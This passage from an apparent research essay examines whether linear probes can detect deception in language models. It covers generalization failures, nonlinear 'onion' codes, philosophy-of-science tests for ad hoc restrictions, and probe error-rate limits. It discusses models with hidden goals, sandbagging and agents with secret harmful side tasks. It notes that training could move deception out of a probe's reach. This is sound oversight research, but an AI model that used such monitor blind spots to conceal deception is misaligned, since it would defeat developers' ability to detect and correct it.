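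At the final layer, the probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations. A linear probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the bit was still linearly decodable. Someone who saw only the first result could have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth from probes. The second probe had twice as many training examples and had labels for the rival conversations, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two meanings.

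An apparent change of direction can therefore come partly from the probe. In another experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions for playing the game and trained a new probe on ally conversations for each set of instructions. These probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rivals, as if some instructions reversed the model's representation of truth. But a single fixed probe scored at least 0.875 on every set. With one set of instructions, the new probe scored 0.080 on rivals and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfect on allies.

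Yoo and Skapars found something similar for deception when they trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations in role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. It scored 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. They then restricted the probe to a few principal components of the role-playing activations, which they chose using labeled examples from the dataset being tested. They still fitted the probe's weights only to the role-playing data. With about 15 components, the scores rose to 0.929 and 0.832, close to those of probes trained directly on those datasets.

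So the role-playing data already contained a direction that worked on other datasets, but ordinary training had mixed it with features specific to role-playing. To find the useful components without labels from the other dataset, Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to describe each component and judge how well it would generalize. This achieved 78% of the possible improvement for insider trading, but only 25% for underperformance. The study shows that a good linear solution exists, but it does not test whether a nonlinear one would be better, because every step of the method was linear.

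The model's own directions sometimes change. In a harder version of Jayabahu's game, the prompt doesn't state the bit, so the model has to infer it from two queue lengths and a rule such as "The overflow bit is 1 if P is holding fewer than Q". Jayabahu built the task so that the bit is an XOR of two simpler facts. A linear probe could not read the bit in the first 16 layers of Gemma-2-9B but read it perfectly in later ones, so the model had computed the XOR and stored the result linearly. But probes trained on the stated bit scored as low as 0.282 on the inferred bit, while probes trained on the inferred bit reached 1.000.

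These experiments suggest that most known failures come from directions that differ between settings or from training data that fit more than one direction. The evidence is less direct for deception than for truth. Jayabahu's probes decode the secret bit, but a deception detector would also have to compare the bit with the model's answer. Adding the recovered direction to the activations also had little effect on the model's behavior. At the layers and strengths tested, it made the reward-trained Gemma model answer truthfully at most twice in 1,000 trials.

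Hollinsworth and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that broad training can produce a linear probe that works on new kinds of deception. Their dataset, FIBS, has about 163,000 transcripts from 28 sources, mostly conversations written by other models. They tested the probes on AI agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. In the larger models, most probes, including linear ones, scored above 0.90, and performance was still improving when the training data ran out.

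However, after each action, the researchers add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The question may help the probe by causing the model to compare its actions with its instructions, so the result doesn't show that deception was linearly decodable during the action. In a separate test on models with hidden goals, the model's relative probability of admitting the goal detected lies about as well as the most complex probe.

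### What equal scores can and cannot show

Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared probes of different complexity. Their linear and multilayer probes read the same token at the same six layers, while two larger probes read many tokens and combined information across layers. The four probes scored within 0.05 of each other on the side-task test in all of the larger models except Kimi K3, where the linear probe scored 0.89, the multilayer probe 0.94 and the two larger probes 0.98.

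The probes that scored 0.89 and 0.94 had the same input, so the gap between them is the clearest sign in these studies that a model may hold information about deception in a form that a linear probe misses. However, the gap was measured in only one model, and it could also have arisen because one probe fitted the training data better than the other. The further gain to 0.98 is weaker evidence of nonlinearity because the larger probes had access to more of the transcript.

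Equal scores mean different things depending on whether they are high or low. When both probes score 0.998, as on HaluEval, the property is linearly decodable on those inputs, and a hidden code isn't needed to explain the scores. When both score near 0.5, the model may not encode the property, the probes may have learned the wrong direction, or the model may encode the property in a form that neither probe can decode. Linear and multilayer probes also scored almost equally on the onion codes in small recurrent networks, where both failed to recover sequences that the networks could repeat. The similar scores of the logistic and quadratic probes in Mistral therefore don't rule out an onion code. The evidence against a nonlinear code in Mistral is that linear probes scored high when trained on the type of lie they were tested on.

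Some methods for finding hidden encodings would also miss an onion representation. Moustafa and colleagues trained a linear classifier, deleted the direction it used from the activations, and repeated the process. This could reveal a second copy of the information along another direction, but the layers of an onion share the same directions. In the smallest example, h = s₁ + 0.1s₂, deleting the first token's direction also deletes the second token.

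Vicidomini tested whether magnitude indicates truth by measuring each activation's distance from the origin in the plane of the two main directions. The AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.56, close to guessing. This is evidence against a simple code in which true statements have larger activations than false ones, at least at one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The test would not detect an onion representation, which depends on the relative sizes of its layers.

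A high score also applies only to the property that the researchers labeled. In these benchmarks, they labeled whether a statement is true, whether an answer is a lie, or whether an agent is pursuing a side task, but not what a model plans to say several steps later. A probe could therefore score 0.99 at detecting the current lie and still miss a lie planned for later and stored in an onion code.

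## Is a claim restricted to deception principled or ad hoc?

Probe experiments can show that a model represents deception linearly for the lies that researchers have collected. To trust a probe on other lies, a developer also needs a reason to expect linearity there, which the strong hypothesis would have provided. The restricted claim keeps the conclusion that models represent deception-relevant concepts linearly but gives up the general rule behind it. Scientists often narrow a rule after finding exceptions, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes only to avoid admitting a mistake. Philosophers of science have proposed ways to tell the difference, and by their standards, whether this restriction is principled depends largely on how someone draws the boundary around deception.

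### What the counterexamples take away

The argument from the strong hypothesis to a deception probe has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model represents every feature it uses as a direction.
2. Deception is a feature that the model uses.
3. Therefore, the model represents deception as a direction.

The circle of weekdays and the onion code refute premise 1 but not the conclusion, because neither experiment involved deception. A defender can therefore narrow premise 1 to concepts relevant to deception.

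Physicists narrow laws in much the same way. According to Hooke's law, the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the stretch. This holds for small stretches and fails for large ones, and engineers still rely on it. But anyone can measure the stretch, and the limit makes sense because almost any smooth curve is close to straight over a short enough interval.

"Deception-relevant" describes what a researcher hopes to detect, not a property of the network. Restricting the claim to deception-relevant concepts is like restricting Hooke's law to springs on which people's lives depend. The restricted law might be true of every such spring, but not because lives depend on them. The restriction also makes the argument circular, because the premise that deception-relevant concepts have directions already contains the conclusion that deception has one.

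A counterexample can weaken a claim without contradicting it. Suppose a researcher gives the strong hypothesis a 60% chance of being true and thinks that, if it is false, deception has a 50% chance of being linear. The researcher's confidence in linear deception is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the circle of weekdays rules out the strong hypothesis and reveals nothing else about deception, that confidence falls to 0.5.

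A defender might instead argue from the many linear features that researchers have found. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists linear representations of sentiment, political perspective, truthfulness and, in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, deception itself. This is better support than the restriction alone, but most researchers used tools designed to find directions. Such a search would produce a long list of linear features whether they made up 95% of all features or 30%. The survey also lists nearly 40 papers that assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method, and six that report counterexamples. Nobody knows whether a nonlinear method would have worked better where researchers never tried one. The result for deception in Claude counts for more than the others, but it covers only one model and doesn't justify restricting the claim to deception.

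### Disowning a counterexample afterwards

Defenders of the weak hypothesis can respond to any nonlinear feature by saying, after the fact, that the hypothesis never covered it. Lee and colleagues call untestable claims that use the hypothesis as a slogan "not even wrong", a phrase they take from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli.

The restricted claim is less vulnerable because it names a concept. If a model deceived people and no linear probe could detect the deception, the claim would be false for that model. But the word "relevant" lets a defender exclude counterexamples. If researchers find that a model stores the user's beliefs along a curve that a linear probe cannot read, a defender can reply that a detector doesn't need the user's beliefs, so they were never relevant. If linear probes then miss a model's false denials, the defender can reply that the model was playing a role and wasn't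 deceiving anyone. Either reply might be correct, but if a defender decides what the claim covers after seeing each result, no result could refute it.

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) accepted that logic alone cannot stop a scientist from saving any theory by adding an assumption, changing a definition, or doubting the competence of whoever found the problem. He quoted a warning from the chemist Joseph Black: "A nice adaptation of conditions will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena."

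Popper therefore proposed that scientists should accept an added assumption only if it makes the theory more testable. They may change a definition if the change is useful, but they must then test the theory again as if it were new. Popper approved of Pauli's exclusion principle, which bars two electrons in an atom from sharing the same state. His example of an unacceptable assumption was Fitzgerald and Lorentz's proposal that moving objects contract. In his view, it only restored agreement with an experiment by Michelson and Morley and had no testable consequences of its own.

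A good rescue of a theory makes new predictions, as the discovery of Neptune shows. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Adams and Le Verrier supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus and calculated where it should be. In 1846, observers found Neptune close to that position. Restricting Newton's laws to every planet except Uranus would also have fitted the observations, but it would have predicted nothing new.

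A restriction meets Popper's standard less easily than an added assumption does, because narrowing a claim removes predictions. Any nonlinear feature would refute "all features are linear", but only nonlinear deception would refute "deception is linear". To compensate, the narrower claim has to add something, such as a limit on a probe's error or a prediction about the concepts it leaves out. The theory based on word co-occurrence makes such a prediction, since it derives a circle for the weekdays as well as a line for concepts with two values, but the claim restricted to deception adds nothing of this kind.

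Philosophers still disagree about what makes a hypothesis ad hoc. In *The Hypothesis That Saves the Day*, Boudry (2013) argues that the context in which a hypothesis is proposed matters. That seems right for the claim that deception is represented linearly. The claim sounds like an excuse if it comes from someone who defended the strong hypothesis, that all features are linear, until circular features were found, but it is an ordinary conjecture if it comes from someone who has tested deception probes in several models.

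Scientists also don't have to abandon every theory that has known exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, the philosopher thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory for decades after they noticed that Mercury's orbit did not fit it. He judged a theory by whether its successive versions led to surprising predictions, some of which came true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* reports that Popper, too, accepted that scientists can keep a theory after failed predictions if no rival predicts better.

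By that standard, researchers can reasonably continue to build linear deception probes, since nonlinear ones have rarely done much better. But this doesn't justify trusting the probes in practice. Astronomers could tolerate a small error in Mercury's predicted orbit, whereas a developer who relies on a faulty probe may release a model that deceives its users.

### Euler's formula and its exceptions

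When Chris Olah revised the definition of "linear" in response to the circles, the Anthropic notes recommended Lakatos's book *Proofs and Refutations*, which is about how definitions change when someone finds a counterexample. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, one of the articles that became the book, Lakatos (1963) describes an imaginary class discussing Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The formula is V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

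A pupil then presents a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another pupil, Delta, calls this a monster, not a polyhedron, and changes the definition to exclude it. Delta does the same for the next two counterexamples, a method Lakatos calls "monster-barring". A classmate sarcastically proposes defining a polyhedron as anything for which the formula holds, which would end the argument and leave nothing to investigate.

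In *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, a pupil named Beta accepts the counterexamples and restricts the theorem. Beta first excludes solids with cavities or tunnels, then has to add another exception. Tired of adding exceptions, Beta retreats to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The teacher points out that some convex polyhedra may still be exceptions, and that the restriction may exclude many solids for which the formula is true. Above all, Beta chose the boundary without examining the proof.

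The teacher's own method starts with the proof:

1. Imagine that the surface is made of rubber, cut out one face and stretch the rest flat.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time, keeping track of V − E + F.

A solid shaped like a picture frame breaks the proof at step 1, because its surface cannot be stretched flat. The teacher therefore makes flattening a condition of the theorem. A small cube on top of a larger one meets this condition but gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3, because a single diagonal does not cut the ring-shaped face around the base of the small cube in two. The teacher then adds a second condition, that any diagonal drawn across a face must cut it in two. These conditions don't guarantee that the theorem is safe, but each identifies the step that failed and so explains why the formula fails for those solids.

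### Redefining "feature" or "linear"

Counting something as a feature only if it has a direction would make every feature linear by definition, in every possible network. We still wouldn't know whether deception was a feature, because that would now be the same question as whether deception is represented linearly.

Olah's redefinition, which the circle can satisfy but the onion code cannot, is easier to defend because the idea of including multidimensional features predates the discovery of the circles. Olah admits that the paper that popularized the hypothesis promised an appendix on such features that never appeared.

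By Popper's rule, however, a revised claim needs evidence of its own. Yao and colleagues show how easily researchers can combine evidence for different claims. In a study of how models refuse requests, Arditi and colleagues calculated a vector and used it in two experiments. They added it to the activations, where its length mattered, and erased its direction from the activations, where its length did not. They reported both results as evidence for one refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both experiments but argue they concern different mathematical objects. In the same way, evidence that deception adds and scales, or that a vector can steer it, would not show that a linear probe can read it.

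The linearity claim could also be defended with piecemeal exceptions like Beta's. Someone who had restricted it to features that don't repeat in a cycle would have had to add an exception for the onion code's sequence positions. The survey by Lee and colleagues also lists spiral codes for numbers and chemical elements. Restricting the claim to deception-relevant concepts avoids this growing list of exceptions, much as Beta's retreat to convex polyhedra did. But convexity is connected to the proof, because the surface of a convex polyhedron can always be stretched flat once a face is removed. Nobody has found a similar connection between a concept's relevance to deception and the way a network encodes it.

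### Turning the broken assumption into a condition

To apply the teacher's method to linearity, one first needs a proof to repair. The nearest thing to one is an informal argument about how the next layer reads an activation:

1. The model's later layers use the feature.
2. Each neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of the activation.
3. Therefore, one weighted sum and a threshold are enough to read the feature.

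Step 3 does not follow from the other steps, because it also assumes that the model reads the feature in a single step. This assumption fails when a network combines several weighted sums, which it must do to identify all seven days from a circle. It also fails when a network reads one item, subtracts it and then reads the next, as the small recurrent networks did with their onion codes.

If some neuron in the next layer is active exactly when the model is deceiving someone, then deception must be linearly decodable from that neuron's input, because the neuron's weights and threshold form a linear probe. This condition excludes the day of the week as a whole but not "it is Monday", which a linear probe can detect.

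One might object that this condition is too close to the conclusion. Lakatos's teacher runs into the same problem after proposing to remove the triangles in a way that keeps V − E + F unchanged. A pupil agrees that V − E + F will not change in that case, but this only restates the condition.

The condition is still useful because it replaces a general question about deception with one that researchers can investigate in a particular model. They can look for neurons that respond when the model deceives and check whether switching them off changes its behavior. The argument might fail because attention multiplies a weighted sum from one token position by a weighted sum from another, so a model could react to a mismatch between what it asserts and what it believes without having any neuron for the mismatch. A successful probe doesn't show that the condition holds, since it may be reading information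 that no neuron uses.

### Four restrictions compared

The work of Popper and Lakatos suggests three tests for a restriction:

- **Independent motivation.** There should be a reason for the boundary that would hold even if nobody had found the counterexamples.
- **A class fixed in advance.** Someone who has not seen the results should be able to tell which concepts the claim covers.
- **Predictions that could fail.** The claim's defenders should be able to describe, before an experiment, a result that would count against them.

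The table applies these tests to four ways of restricting the linearity claim.

| Restriction | Excludes the circle? | Excludes the onion? | Independent motivation? | Class fixed in advance? | Could it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By purpose: concepts relevant to deception | Only if weekdays never count as relevant | Only if ordered plans never count as relevant | No | No | Only after someone fixes the class |
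| By form: concepts with two values | The day itself, but not "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the onion refutes it |
| By reading: features that a single neuron reads directly | Yes, for the day as a whole | Yes, for every symbol after the first | Yes | Yes, but membership depends on how the model works | Yes, if someone claims that deception is in the class |
| By direct test: one feature in a named model and layer, on a stated distribution | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

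As people usually state it, the restriction by purpose fails all three tests. That makes it an ad hoc reply to the counterexamples, though it could still be true. Its boundary is also awkward, because a lie about the day of a meeting involves the weekdays.

The restriction by form passes the tests but is false, because an onion code can hide a token that takes only two values. If a defender adds that the network must have enough room for a linear code, the claim depends on how networks store and read information, much like the restriction by reading. The restriction by reading is the best explained, but someone would have to show that deception meets its condition.

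The direct test does not explain why a feature would be linear. It excludes the circle and the onion only because it covers one feature in one model, and it leaves open how other features, or the same feature in other models, are represented. But a developer with labeled examples can run it.

### What the definition by Lee and colleagues requires

Lee and colleagues have written the direct test as a formula. A researcher first chooses a model, a layer and token position, a feature and an evaluation distribution D. For an input x, let h(x) be the activation and let y(x) be the correct label, such as 1 for a deceptive answer and 0 for an honest one. The researcher also chooses a loss function ℓ, which gives a penalty for each wrong answer, and a tolerance ε. The model represents the feature linearly if there are weights W and a number b such that

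E[ℓ(W h(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε

Here E is the average over inputs drawn from D. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this average is the probe's error rate. With ε = 1%, some linear probe must be right at least 99% of the time. Lee and colleagues also ask researchers to state whether they are claiming only that a probe can read the feature or also that the model uses it, which requires an intervention to test.

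The tolerance makes this stricter than a test of statistical significance. Lee and colleagues describe studies that test whether a linear decoder does better than chance. With enough examples, a probe that is right only 51% of the time can pass such a test, although it is too inaccurate to rely on.

The condition "there are weights" is easy to meet if D contains few examples. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 labeled examples and activations with 4,096 entries. Unless the activations lie in some special arrangement, a linear probe can separate those examples perfectly under any labeling, even a random one. If D consisted of just those examples, almost every property would count as linear. D therefore has to include inputs beyond the training examples, and the researcher has to estimate the error on new ones.

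### A probe that never fires

Even when a researcher applies the definition correctly, it doesn't guarantee that a detector works. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. A probe with all its weights at zero and b = −1 gives every answer a score of −1, so it never flags anything. It is wrong only about the deceptive answers, so its error rate is 0.01%, far below a tolerance of 1%.

If the share of deceptive cases is no greater than the allowed error rate ε, a probe that never fires passes the test. Deception would then count as linearly represented in any model tested on these inputs, including one with random weights or one that represents deception with a nonlinear onion code.

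The reason is that the overall error combines two kinds of mistake in very unequal amounts:

error = p × (share of lies missed) + (1 − p) × (share of honest answers flagged)

If only 0.01% of answers are lies (p = 0.0001), missing every lie adds only 0.01% to a probe's overall error. A limit on overall error would have to be 0.001% to guarantee that the probe misses at most 10% of lies. To meet that limit, the probe would also have to flag almost no honest answers.

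A researcher could instead test on equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers. An error of at most 1% would then mean that the probe misses at most 2% of the lies. But lies will be rarer in use, so the researcher still needs separate error rates for honest and deceptive answers. Reporting the AUROC would expose the probe that never fires, which scores 0.5, but would not show how many lies a probe misses at a particular threshold.

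### Separate limits for honest and deceptive answers

The repair is to set one limit for each kind of mistake. A single choice of w and b must satisfy both conditions:

- P(w·h + b > 0, given that the answer is honest) ≤ α
- P(w·h + b ≤ 0, given that the answer is deceptive) ≤ β

Both conditions must apply to the same probe, because a probe that never fires meets the limit for honest answers and one that always fires meets the limit for deceptive ones. Neither limit is defined in terms of how common deception is, but the right choice of α depends on it. If one answer in 10,000 is a lie, almost every alarm would be false at an α of 1%. If β is 10% and a probe just meets both limits, α would have to be about 0.009% for half of its alarms to be correct.

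Testing these limits takes a lot of data. If a probe catches all of 29 randomly chosen lies, a researcher can be 95% confident that it misses no more than 10% of such lies. But if only one answer in 10,000 is a lie, the researcher would have to check about 290,000 answers to find 29 lies. To show with the same confidence that the probe flags no more than 0.009% of honest answers, the researcher would have to run it on about 33,000 of them without a false alarm.

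A probe can have a low average miss rate and still miss every lie of one kind. If false denials make up no more than a tenth of the test lies, a probe that misses all of them but catches every fabrication still meets a 10% limit on missed lies. The probe trained on artificial lies in Mistral came close to this pattern. It caught most lies in one game but almost no false denials of dangerous knowledge. A developer who knows about several kinds of lie should therefore set a limit for each.

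### New inputs and further training

Passing these tests does not show that a probe will detect lies outside the test distribution. Suppose a probe misses 10% of lies of the kinds in its test set, and 20% of the lies a model tells in use are of new kinds. If the probe misses all the new ones, its overall miss rate is 0.8 × 10% + 20% = 28%. If all the lies are of new kinds, it could miss every one. More test data of the old kinds would not lower this worst-case rate. Only a theory of why models encode deception linearly could justify a lower one for untested kinds of lie, and the direct test does not provide such a theory.

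The definition by Lee and colleagues also requires only that suitable weights exist, but a developer has to use one particular set. If the direction of deception differs between familiar and new lies, the developer's probe may miss the new lies even though a suitable linear probe for them exists.

Further training creates the same difficulty. Lee and colleagues note that the universe doesn't become a different one while physicists gather evidence about it, whereas a language model can change during study. Under their definition, a model with new weights is a new model and needs a new test. Training might rotate the direction of deception, so that the old probe fails but a new one would work. It might also move the information into a nonlinear form, particularly if developers reward the model for not triggering the probe. Developers can repeat the test after every round of training, but this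 requires new labeled examples, including examples of any new way of lying the model has learned.
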